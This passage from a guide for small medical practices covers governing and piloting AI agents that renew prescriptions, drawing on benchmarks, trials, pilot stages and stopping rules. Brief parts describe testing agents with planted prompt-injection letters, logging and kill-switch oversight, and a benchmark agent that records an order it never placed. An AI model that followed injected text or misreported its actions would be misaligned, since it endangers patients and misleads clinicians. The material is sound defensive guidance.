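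The agent also needs its own account. If it works under a doctor's login, no one can tell from the log whether the doctor or the agent sent a prescription, and the practice cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking out the doctor. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes tool permissions that persist after the original use has ended. It proposes a register that lists every agent and its owner, a switch that stops an agent while it is running, and a retirement procedure that cancels its credentials. A practice with one agent can keep the register as a single line in a spreadsheet. Cancelling credentials matters more, because otherwise a vendor's software could still read, for example, 12,000 records after a trial ends.

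Logs let the practice check that the limits are working. Danielle Bitterman, a lead author on the field guide, told Walsh that her team logs every step to make sure the agents use only the permitted tools and databases. If the log doesn't also record what the agent read, a reviewer looking at a wrong dose cannot tell whether the agent overlooked the hospital's letter or never received it.

The practice should send the planted messages again after every upgrade, because each new model version may respond differently to them. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, a grid of test measures for agents, treats prompt injection as a risk to manage while the agent runs, and the scope of the agent's access as something to settle beforehand.

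### Gates instead of an average

Suppose the hypothetical practice scores itself nine out of ten on seven of the eight conditions and zero on the fallback, because it has already given the staff hours to something else. The average is about 7.9, which looks like a comfortable pass, but if the vendor suspends the agent after a fault, nobody will have time to deal with the 120 patients who ask for their medicines.

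Giving the fallback more weight barely helps, because it would have to count almost six times as much as each of the other conditions before the average fell below five. The problem is averaging itself, which lets strength in one condition offset weakness in another, even though excellent logs can't get a patient's insulin renewed.

Essential conditions therefore work better as gates, each of which the practice must pass separately. Mass General Brigham used gates for its agent's performance. Before deployment, the agent had to score at least 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of real side effects it finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. At least 80% of its alerts had to be correct, the median alert had to arrive within two days, and human reviewers had to disagree with it on fewer than 10% of notes. Missing any one of these thresholds would have meant failure, however well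 the agent did on the others. It met all four over twelve weeks.

However, the right pass marks depend on the task. The team also set a minimum of 75% for the share of side effects found. Missing up to a quarter of them may be acceptable when the purpose is to enrol patients in research, but the same mark would be far too low for spotting hospital letters that halve a dose.

Gates delay the project until the practice meets its weakest condition, and patients wait longer for their renewals. People who want the project to go ahead may also record a doubtful result as a pass, so the tests should produce evidence another person can inspect, such as a rota, a letter from the insurer or the results of a switch-off day. The delay is smaller if each gate applies to one action at one level of delegation. Without the insurer's letter, the practice cannot let the agent send metformin prescriptions,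 but the agent can still prepare them for a clinician to approve. If the owner and deputy are both away in August, the agent can go back to preparing prescriptions until one of them returns. Once the practice has passed every gate, it can still use a score to decide what to improve next.

### What the published frameworks assess

The main published frameworks overlap less than their titles suggest, because each was written to assess a different thing.

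Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, sums up the principle of the AMA's October 2026 framework as AI having to earn clinical authority through evidence. The agent also has to keep performing well afterwards, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. Four questions guide the framework, covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The hypothetical practice has to answer these questions before it can assess its readiness, and its written scope of permitted actions is the natural place to do so. The answers define the task, and the practice then has to assess separately whether its records and staff can support it.

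AHRQ concentrates on the product. It suggests that hospitals judge AI tools on five criteria:

- accuracy and validation in the relevant patients
- known risks, including how often the tool invents information
- openness about data sources, updates and limits
- fit with existing systems and workflows
- effects on equity, safety and clinical decisions

These five criteria make good questions for a vendor. AHRQ adds that clinicians should ask where a tool is less reliable and whether anyone has studied its effect on patients' outcomes. When the answers are missing, it advises clinicians to proceed cautiously and watch the output closely. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts notes, but if an agent sends prescriptions, missing answers are a reason to withhold write access. A product could also meet all five criteria in a practice where nobody has time to read its output, which is why AHRQ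 treats staff training and monitoring separately.

CHAI's guidance is about how to design and test an agent. Its July guide would require an authenticated person to attest to an agent's output before it enters the patient record, with a clear mark on whatever the agent added or changed. Under that rule, the hypothetical practice's agent could not renew metformin at A3 and file its own note, because a person would have to confirm the entry. CHAI also suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same job, and then asking what an agent might get wrong that a person almost certainly would not, such as silently continuing when it should have stopped. Eight of the nine organisations that led the work group are companies, and the ninth is Duke. Vendors' interests do not seem to have softened the guide much, since CHAI warns in it that many workflows need no agent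 and would do better with fixed, validated software. Metformin renewals that follow a simple path may be among those workflows.

Prakash and colleagues use a four-level maturity model to assess the whole organisation. At the ad hoc level, single-purpose agents work in isolation. At the managed level, the organisation has shared access controls and logs. At the integrated level, agents share information under common policies, and at the optimised level, a central system coordinates them. The model is useful for a hospital with forty agents, but it does not measure readiness for a given task. A practice with one well-controlled agent has no reason to aim for the top level, and a hospital at that level could still install a renewal agent that cannot read faxes.

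### Whether a readiness score predicts safe use

A convincing test would score many practices for readiness before they installed an agent, then count the errors that reached patients. The sample would need to be large because serious errors are rare and staff fail to report some of them. It would also have to include practices with low scores, which the organizers might be reluctant to do.

The evidence so far is much weaker. Prakash and colleagues ran computer simulations of invented small, medium and large organisations. Their framework cut incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance, but that result depends on their assumptions about how likely each event was and how often each form of governance would catch it. Even in the simulation, only about a fifth of the organisations using the framework reached the second maturity level within six months, and about 80% of the benefit disappeared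 when adoption stalled. A real practice that writes policies and then ignores them could plausibly lose much of the benefit too.

CHAI acknowledges that the field has no accepted gold standard for evaluating agents. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* says that reviewers kept sources not based on clinical deployment if they offered insight into safety or control. This is sensible for early guidance, but it means some of the measures come from outside clinical care. A smaller version of the grid, also titled CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, marks 32 places where measures are missing. It has no measures designed specifically for how agents read health data or hand work over to people, and a renewal agent depends on both.

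A readiness score is sensible, but very little data supports it. The gates are easier to defend because each one guards against a failure that is simple to describe. For example, a practice with no fallback will struggle when the agent stops, and no one needs a trial to know that. Passing all eight gates removes some known ways of failing, but it doesn't show how often the agent will be wrong.

### What a small practice can borrow

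Few small practices could copy what Mass General Brigham built. Gallifant and colleagues estimate that even the most basic set-up for running such tools costs $0.6 million to $1 million a year, including three to five full-time posts, and they advise against using a set-up that basic for general agentic work in clinical care. For a practice with eight clinicians, the lower figure is $75,000 per clinician each year. The estimate is for institutions that run their own systems. A practice that rents an agent built into its record software pays for part of this work through the vendor's fee, and depends on the vendor to have done it properly.

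Paperwork is the easiest thing for a practice to borrow. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes an eight-step toolkit from the AMA and Manatt Health that ranges from executive accountability to vendor evaluation and staff preparation, and includes worksheets, sample forms and example policies. They wrote it for health systems, so a practice of eight would merge most of the committees into one meeting. A hospital that already runs the same agent may share its security review, contract terms and planted test messages.

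Practices can also share the repeated testing. Suppose the vendor updates its model every month and a full set of tests takes 20 hours. One practice alone would spend 240 hours a year, while ten practices with the same agent and record system could take turns and average 24 hours each. Every practice would still need a few dozen test cases of its own, because some documents, such as crookedly scanned letters from a particular hospital, may reach only one of the ten.

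The practice has to meet the remaining conditions itself. A larger body can provide a form for naming the clinical owner, but it cannot free time in that doctor's schedule. It also has no record of how many errors the practice's eight clinicians made last year, and it will not handle the calls when the agent is down and 120 patients need their tablets.

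## Evidence that an agent can do the task

A vendor tells the hypothetical practice that its renewal agent is 95% accurate. The practice needs to know what the vendor tested it on, because a score on exam questions is worth much less than the same score on live patients. Evidence about medical AI comes in five main kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Exam questions test what a model knows.
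- Simulated records let an agent look things up and place orders in a copy of a record system, where it cannot hurt anyone.
- Retrospective notes are real notes that experts have already read and labelled.
- In live use without effect on care, often called shadow mode, the agent works on current patients but only researchers see its output.
- Controlled trials compare what happens to patients with and without the system.

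Even a strong trial of a system that advises clinicians is only indirect evidence about an agent that sends prescriptions, so it matters whether the system in each study advised or acted.

### Exam questions and harmful advice

Google's Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites that figure alongside an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patients' questions unsafe. The two results come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Unlike a patient asking for more tablets, an exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options.

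*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts harm instead of correct answers. It contains 100 cases drawn from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm could result from carrying each one out wrongly or leaving it out. Twenty language models and four specialised clinical tools wrote advice on the cases.

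Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than inaction. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. All the systems gave advice only. Omissions matter for the renewal agent too, because it could copy the dose correctly but fail to detect that the kidney test is two years old.

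### Simulated patients and test records

Microsoft's diagnostic system chooses questions and tests one at a time, as a doctor would. It beat generalist physicians on simulated cases and chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The system only gave advice, and it was tested on case descriptions rather than real patients.

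MedAgentBench comes closer to a renewal agent's work. It gives an agent one attempt at each of 300 tasks written by clinicians, such as finding a test result or placing an order, in a working copy of a patient record. In the original 2025 results, the best model completed about 70% of the tasks and the worst 4%, according to *Medmarks* (2026). In July, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 97.3% for a model version trained specifically for this benchmark, 94.0% for the general version its developers released, and 93.7% for the best competing model.

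Some of that rise may not carry over to other work, since the developers trained the specialised version on invented tasks that used the same kinds of record entry. Before that training, the model often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code, so the record system rejected the entry. Such failures are fairly safe because somebody can see them, but the system would accept a correctly formatted prescription for the wrong dose.

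Most MedAgentBench tasks need only one step. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 longer tasks, based on real consultations and reviewed by a panel of physicians. Each needs about 27 calls to the record system or other tools. The agent might have to read several years of results, choose a treatment, order it and write up the plan. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. It left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning more often than it reached a plainly wrong conclusion, which was rare. Sometimes it wrote the right order in its note but never placed it. In the hypothetical practice, the record would then show a renewal that the pharmacy had never received.

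*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 75 tasks based on real patient data to test some of the models released since the May test. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks. An agent fails many of them if it gets any part wrong. The hardest categories include reading CT and MRI scans, which no renewal agent has to do. Another hard category, finding every error planted in a set of patient records, is closer to a renewal agent's work.

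The agents in MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench did act, but only on test records. Those in HealthAgentBench analysed files and submitted answers.

### Old notes, then live ones

Mass General Brigham's agent for detecting the side effects of cancer immunotherapy has been through two further stages of testing. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) first ran it on 263 old notes that experts had labelled. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is used in one of the hospital's gates, was 0.92 for detecting a current side effect but only 0.66 for grading severity. Most of the grading mistakes involved the middle grades, which can be hard for people too because the notes often leave out details the grade depends on, such as how many times a day a patient has diarrhoea.

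The researchers then ran the agent silently on 884 new notes between May and July 2025. It scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These scores pool detection with other labels, so they are not exactly comparable with the 0.92, but Gallifant and colleagues also describe a real decline. They attribute it to newer note templates and a wider range of patients and writing styles than in the development notes. The agent's severity ratings matched those of the human reviewers in 62% of notes.

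The agent labelled notes and did not affect patients' care. It was tested in only one health system, so its performance could drop more at a hospital elsewhere. The hypothetical practice should also expect some drop if its vendor's figures come from old records.

### Trials with patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool reads what the clinician types during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The tool only advises clinicians, who must look at a red alert before continuing but still make every decision.

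*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the documentation found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the paper's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

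*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial in which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly.

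The tool improved the records without a detectable improvement in patients' health, so a vendor's evidence of better documentation is not enough to prove better care. The trial showed no sign of harm from the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events such as hospital admission or death.

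The latest prospective study of a conversational diagnostic system is much smaller. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses, with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. The Lancet published the study in October, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

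A physician watched every patient's chat with AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, and could stop it on any of four grounds, including potential harm. No physician had to stop a chat, but physicians corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). For the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source of the treatment plans rated AMIE's about as safe as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's plans.

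AMIE gave advice, and a clinician saw each of the 98 patients afterwards. There were no safety stops in 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb the practice used for its baseline. The study had no comparison group. After 50 chats, the researchers switched to a faster model because of delays, so the results combine two systems.

### How much of the evidence is about actions

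None of these studies let a system change a real patient's treatment without a clinician's decision. That is typical of the field. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, list 29 agents and grade the evidence for each:

| Tier | Evidence | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| E1 | Early testing, in simulation or small live studies | 9 |
| E2 | Prospective comparison in clinical work, not randomised | 0 |
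| E3 | Randomised or similar trial showing effects that matter to patients | 0 |

The 20 agents at E0 include scheduling, billing and insurance products. The list dates from July and doesn't cover every agent. But Xu and colleagues' earlier survey of 223 studies also found research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings.

There is even less evidence for nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases up to September 2026 and found 28 relevant reports. Only 13 described a system that met the review's definition of an agent, and only two of those tested one in live work with nurses. Professionals kept the final decision in every clinical workflow that involved patients. No study examined who is accountable for an agent's error, or what happens to the patient afterwards.

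Practices already let software fill appointments and answer messages, but there is a gap in the published evidence. Some health systems may have good results that they have not published. But a practice that wants to let an agent send metformin prescriptions will not find a randomised trial of such an agent in these reviews.

### Ten steps at 98%

Without such trials, a practice may have to rely on scores for single steps, which make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and fails nearly one time in five.

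| Success at each step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 27 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 25% |
| 98% | 89% | 82% | 58% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The metformin renewal described earlier had six steps. At 98% each, about 14 of the practice's 120 daily requests would contain an error somewhere.

In practice, an agent's errors tend to occur together. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record, everything it does next is wrong too, and a confusing record is confusing at every step. With ten steps that are each 98% reliable, the agent would complete 80% of tasks correctly if no task contained more than one error, and 98% if all the errors fell in the same 2% of tasks. The 82% expected if errors were independent is therefore near the pessimistic end. But linked errors can be harder to catch, because the prescription, the note and the message to the patient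 all agree with one another.

Repeated runs of PhysicianBench show this clustering. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 46.3% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all three attempts for about 10% of tasks and on at least one for about 85%. Liu and colleagues measured 28% and 57%. The model could do some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever, so retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. A practice could therefore gain a lot by finding out which requests its agent handles reliably and delegating only those.

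Checks between steps can help more than a slightly better model. If a check catches half the errors at each step and the agent corrects them, success on the ten-step task rises from 82% to 90%. If it catches nine in ten, success rises to 98%. But a check that wrongly stops 1% of correct steps would interrupt about one in ten of these tasks, and a clinician would have to finish them.

The immunotherapy agent has such a check. It runs the detection step three times, and another model resolves any disagreement. This raised its F1 score on the old notes from 0.78 to 0.92 and roughly doubled the running cost. But repetition only removes errors that vary from one run to the next. If a model always misreads a certain abbreviation, all three runs will give the same wrong dose. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer advice than models from one company reviewing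 their own work, which suggests that different companies' models make somewhat different mistakes. A fixed rule that blocks any change of dose isn't subject to the model's errors.

Adding supporting software can also make an agent worse at completing tasks. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested eight agents with and without a layer of healthcare-specific software, and most did better with it. But on one set of administrative tasks, GPT-5.4's score for intermediate steps rose from 54% to 63% with the software, while its success on whole tasks fell from 27% to 11%. If a vendor reported only the step scores, the agent would appear to have improved.

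### What an average hides

Suppose a practice that handles 30,000 prescription renewals a year is choosing between two hypothetical agents. The first gets 98% right, and all 600 of its errors send the prescription to the wrong branch of the pharmacy. The second gets 99.5% right but is much more dangerous, because 30 of its 150 errors renew a drug that a hospital had stopped.

A small test would probably miss the difference. Thirty dangerous errors in 30,000 renewals is a rate of one in 1,000, so a test of 300 cases would have about a 74% chance of containing none. A pilot therefore needs a separate count of severe errors and a sample large enough to include them.

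An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the agent works badly. Suppose the agent is right for 97% of patients whose hospital letters arrive as typed text, but only 77% of those whose letters arrive as scans. If one patient in ten has scanned letters, the vendor can accurately report a score of 95% even though the agent is wrong for nearly a quarter of the patients with scanned letters.

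Published results vary in the same way. The immunotherapy agent did worst at detecting current myocarditis, a potentially fatal inflammation of the heart muscle, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.96 for hepatitis. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed nearly 60% of tasks in endocrinology, the specialty that covers diabetes, but 29% in kidney and urinary medicine. These percentages are rough because the benchmark's 100 tasks are spread over eight groups of specialties, but the difference still matters for a metformin renewal, which depends on both fields.

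The studies excluded some groups of patients and underrepresented others. Only 1.5% of patients in the randomised trial at Penda were over 55, whereas many people who need repeat prescriptions are older and take several medicines. The AMIE study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English and anyone who could chat only on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or over. AMIE may do just as well with patients unlike those in the study, but the 90% figure is not evidence that it does.

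Every model performed worse when Wu and colleagues changed the wording of cases in ways that should not have affected the advice.

### What to ask a vendor

The hypothetical practice could ask its vendor for the following:

- **The task and the version.** The results should be for renewing prescriptions, from the model version the practice would receive. The vendor should also state whether the agent sent prescriptions in the test or only prepared them.
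- **Whole tasks.** The vendor should report how often the agent completes a renewal correctly on the first attempt, and how often it gets the same request right every time.
- **Live results.** These should come from a practice that had no part in building the agent, with the score on old records alongside. If there was no drop between the two, the vendor should explain how it looked for one.
- **Severe errors.** The practice needs the number of errors, the number of cases tested and a description of each severe error. The count has to include requests that the agent should have passed to a clinician but didn't.
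- **Subgroups.** For this practice, the important ones are patients over 75, people with kidney disease, people who write in another language and those with scanned letters. A percentage without the number of patients behind it is not much use.
- **A comparison.** The vendor should show how clinicians and a simple set of rules did on the same cases. In the immunotherapy study, a search for 779 keywords detected side effects about as well as some of the language models, or better.

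Judging by the published evidence, few vendors will be able to supply all of this in late 2026. Without the live results, the practice can still let the agent prepare prescriptions for clinicians to approve, but it doesn't yet have good grounds to let the agent send them.

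## Designing a pilot: entry conditions, stages and stopping rules

A pilot is a test that the agent can fail. Before it starts, the practice writes down which results would end it, who will decide, and on what date. A gradual rollout can also start with a few patients and add more each month, but the practice has already decided to adopt the agent and is only choosing how fast. If the agent renews a wrong dose in week three, the error may end a pilot, whereas in a rollout the vendor fixes the fault and the schedule continues.

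A practice can turn a pilot into a rollout by accident. If it signs a three-year contract or reassigns the staff time spent on renewals, it will find it hard to stop even if the results are bad. The hypothetical practice should sign only for the length of the pilot, and keep staff scheduled for the six hours a day that renewals now take until it has made its final decision.

### Choosing the first task

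*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, recommends piloting tasks that are frequent, painful and measurable, and whose results a person can approve. A clinic also has to consider what happens to the patient when the agent is wrong.

A pilot task should be frequent, so that evidence builds up quickly. If a task comes up twice a week, the practice will see about 100 cases in a year, and even if the agent makes no mistakes in them, its true error rate could still be 3%. Narrow tasks are easier to test because fewer things can vary. The task should also have a long correction window, which is the time between an action and the moment its harm becomes permanent, so that staff can correct mistakes. The practice also needs to know how often its clinicians get the same task wrong.

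A pilot task should have a right answer that a second person can check. *The silent trial*, a study of software that reads kidney ultrasound scans, counted an obstruction as real if surgeons had operated on it. Whether they operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes, according to the paper. Checking whether a prescription renewal matches the dose in the latest hospital letter is easier, and two clinicians who check separately will nearly always agree.

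Metformin renewals for patients with stable kidney results meet all these criteria except, perhaps, frequency. If ten of the practice's 120 daily requests are for metformin, it receives only 2,500 a year. The practice can partly solve this by testing the agent on all 120 requests and later delegating only the metformin ones. Results for matching the patient and reading hospital letters carry over because those steps work the same way for every medicine, but only the metformin requests test the kidney rule.

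### The four stages

The table shows one possible plan for the hypothetical practice, with invented thresholds.

| Stage | Entry conditions | What the practice measures | Moves on after | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The practice has passed the readiness gates for reading records; the record system blocks everything the agent tries to write | Serious errors, missed hand-overs, results for each group of patients | 300 random requests and 300 planted letters with no serious error | A serious error occurs: the vendor fixes it and the count restarts |
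| Human-confirmed execution | The rota covers the review time; patients know about the agent | Drafts that clinicians correct, and why; minutes per request | 3,000 drafts with no serious error before correction; less clinician time than the baseline | A draft contains a serious error, or the model changes |
| Bounded delegated action, metformin only | The insurer and a lawyer have confirmed cover and legality; the record system enforces the limits | Every renewal on the next working day for six weeks, then a random one in five | Six months without triggering a stopping rule | Any stopping rule applies |
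| Extension | The practice adds one medicine or group of patients at a time | The same measures, separately for the new group | The same conditions | The same rules; older groups go back too if they share the fault |

The clinical owner can suspend the agent without anyone else's approval, but more people should decide whether it moves to the next stage, because the owner has spent months on the project and may want it to succeed. In this practice, the partners could decide together after a clinician who did not run the pilot checks the results. Gallifant and colleagues report that at Mass General Brigham, the clinical informatics team draws up the performance criteria for going live, but the governance board is accountable for them.

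The criteria have to name the exact measure in advance, because a team that chooses its measure afterwards can nearly always find one that the agent passes. The hospital group's side-effect agent passed its 0.75 threshold with a score of 0.91 for detecting any side effect, but it would have failed on a stricter measure, on which it scored 0.72 in its silent run.

#### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, also called a silent trial, the system processes the day's real requests while clinicians handle them as usual. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) treat it as a way to fill a major gap in medical AI, the lack of evidence from the settings where systems will be used. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that ran X-ray prioritisation software in shadow mode, then used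 the results to choose settings and prepare the hospital's safety case.

There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines. Most of the trials reported technical scores such as precision and recall. Far fewer checked the software's output against what was true of the patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely.

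For renewals, a reviewer should look at every case where the agent and the clinician disagreed and at a random sample of those where they agreed. Counting agreements alone is not enough, because both can overlook the same letter. CHAI recommends comparing the steps in an agent's plan with an expert's view of them, because an agent may reach the right dose without having opened the letter that confirms it.

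When an agent asks a patient a question in shadow mode, the rest of the task goes untested because the practice blocks the message and no answer comes back. Shadow mode also does not show how carefully busy clinicians will read the agent's drafts. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) says that a successful silent run does not by itself justify going live, and that each move to a new stage should have its own acceptance criteria, named owners and a way to reverse it.

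#### Human-confirmed execution

During this stage, the practice should count all errors in the agent's original draft, including those the clinician corrects. A wrong dose that the clinician catches still shows what the agent would have sent alone. The log has to keep both the original draft and the corrected version. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) notes that failures and near misses are hard to reconstruct when an agent uses several tools and nobody has recorded every step.

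The practice also has to decide which requests the agent should hand over to a person, and this can matter more than the agent's overall accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases involving questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. Two systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. A practice with 120 requests a day would have to review about 47 of them with the first system and 36 with the second. The second system's stated confidence was probably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

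A target of 76% would be far too low for prescriptions, but the method transfers well. Chatrath and colleagues use one set of cases to choose the rule for handing cases over, freeze the rule, and then test it on a different set. If the practice adjusted its rule until the rule caught every error in March's requests, the practice would need April's requests to test it.

#### Delegation and extension

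When the agent starts sending metformin prescriptions without prior approval, the practice at first reviews all of them the next day. This takes longer than approving them did, but it reveals problems that appear only without that approval. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a similar sequence for an agent that writes clinical notes, in which physicians review every note at first and notes are continuously sampled for accuracy.

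The practice should extend the agent's permissions one medicine at a time. If it adds lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, the agent has to check potassium as well as kidney function, and months of good results with metformin don't show whether it can handle potassium checks correctly.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability p in each renewal, independently of the others. The chance that n renewals contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

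(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and recommend using it to decide how large a pilot has to be.

| Cases checked, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors possible in a year of 30,000 renewals | Checking time at 3 minutes each |
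|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 1,500 hours |

After 300 renewals with no serious errors, the true error rate may well be zero, but the practice has not ruled out 300 serious errors a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would have to check a whole year of renewals, about 30,000, and find no serious errors. That would take one clinician most of a working year. A single serious error would raise the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of renewals checked, so the practice would need to check about 47,000.

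Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume reviewers notice every error. If reviewers notice only half, the bound doubles, and 300 clean renewals rule out only error rates above 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug studies to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report of no harm. The rule also assumes the tested cases resemble future ones. A pilot running from May to July will not include the letters hospitals send in a winter flu season.

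Each group of patients needs its own count, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 30 of the 300 renewals involved scanned letters, the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is nearly 10%. Metformin needs a separate count too. By the time the practice has collected 3,000 clean drafts of all kinds, at 84 a day, about 360 will be for metformin. Those 360 alone rule out a serious error rate above roughly 0.8%, or 21 errors a year.

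Clean results are still useful for common errors. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a system passes all 520 test cases, the odds that it fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it fails once in 2,000 cases rather than once in 1,000 rise by a factor of only 1.3. A small pilot can therefore show that an agent doesn't fail often, but it provides almost no evidence about an error that would kill one patient in 50,000.

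### Rare, catastrophic errors

Practices can learn more about rare errors by pooling their results. Ten practices of this size would handle 30,000 renewals in 25 working days. They would need to use the same model version, settings and definition of a serious error, and they would still have to check every case. They should also report each practice's results separately, because the pooled error rate can look low even when the rate is high at one practice whose hospital sends unusual letters.

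Deliberate test cases need far fewer renewals to check for rare errors. If one renewal in 200 involves a hospital letter that stops or changes the drug, 300 random renewals would include only one or two such letters. The practice could instead plant 300 of them in a test copy of the record, as many as it would normally receive with 60,000 renewals. If the agent handles them all correctly, it probably misses fewer than 1% of these letters, so errors of this kind would affect fewer than one renewal in 20,000.

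So fifteen hours of checking would give a stronger result for this type of error than a year of reviewing everything. Kaur makes the same point with a hypothetical test that an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. Passing it once is as strong evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 ordinary cases without an error are that its error rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But planted cases can test only for errors that somebody has already thought of. The letters also have to be as badly worded and badly scanned as real ones, so old letters from the practice's own files are better than invented ones.

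Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't, provide a third kind of evidence. For example, a clinician might reject a draft prescription for a drug that the hospital had stopped. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a rise in them can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. But the practice cannot use the number of near misses to predict the number of injuries. The industrial safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, which became known as a law. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, points out that this ratio was only an estimate.

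None of these methods can show that unforeseen errors are very rare. To prevent errors that would kill or permanently injure someone, the practice has to rely mainly on limits that work even when the agent fails, such as a record system that rejects any dose change from the agent, or on keeping the decision with a clinician.

### Stopping rules

The practice should write its stopping rules before it sees any results, because people find reasons to excuse an error once they know the details of the case. A sample set could read as follows.

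| If this happens | The practice does this |
|---|---|
| A prescription with a serious error reaches a patient | Suspends the agent that day, contacts the patient, and checks every renewal of the same kind since the last full review |
| The agent closes or processes a request that mentions an urgent symptom without telling a clinician | Suspends the agent that day |
| Two near misses of the same kind occur within ten working days | Returns that kind of request to human-confirmed execution |
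| Clinicians correct nine or more drafts in a block of 200 | Investigates before the next working day and pauses any planned extension |
| Reviews fall more than two working days behind | Stops delegation until staff have caught up |
| The feed of hospital letters or test results fails | Stops delegation until the feed returns and the agent has reread the affected records |
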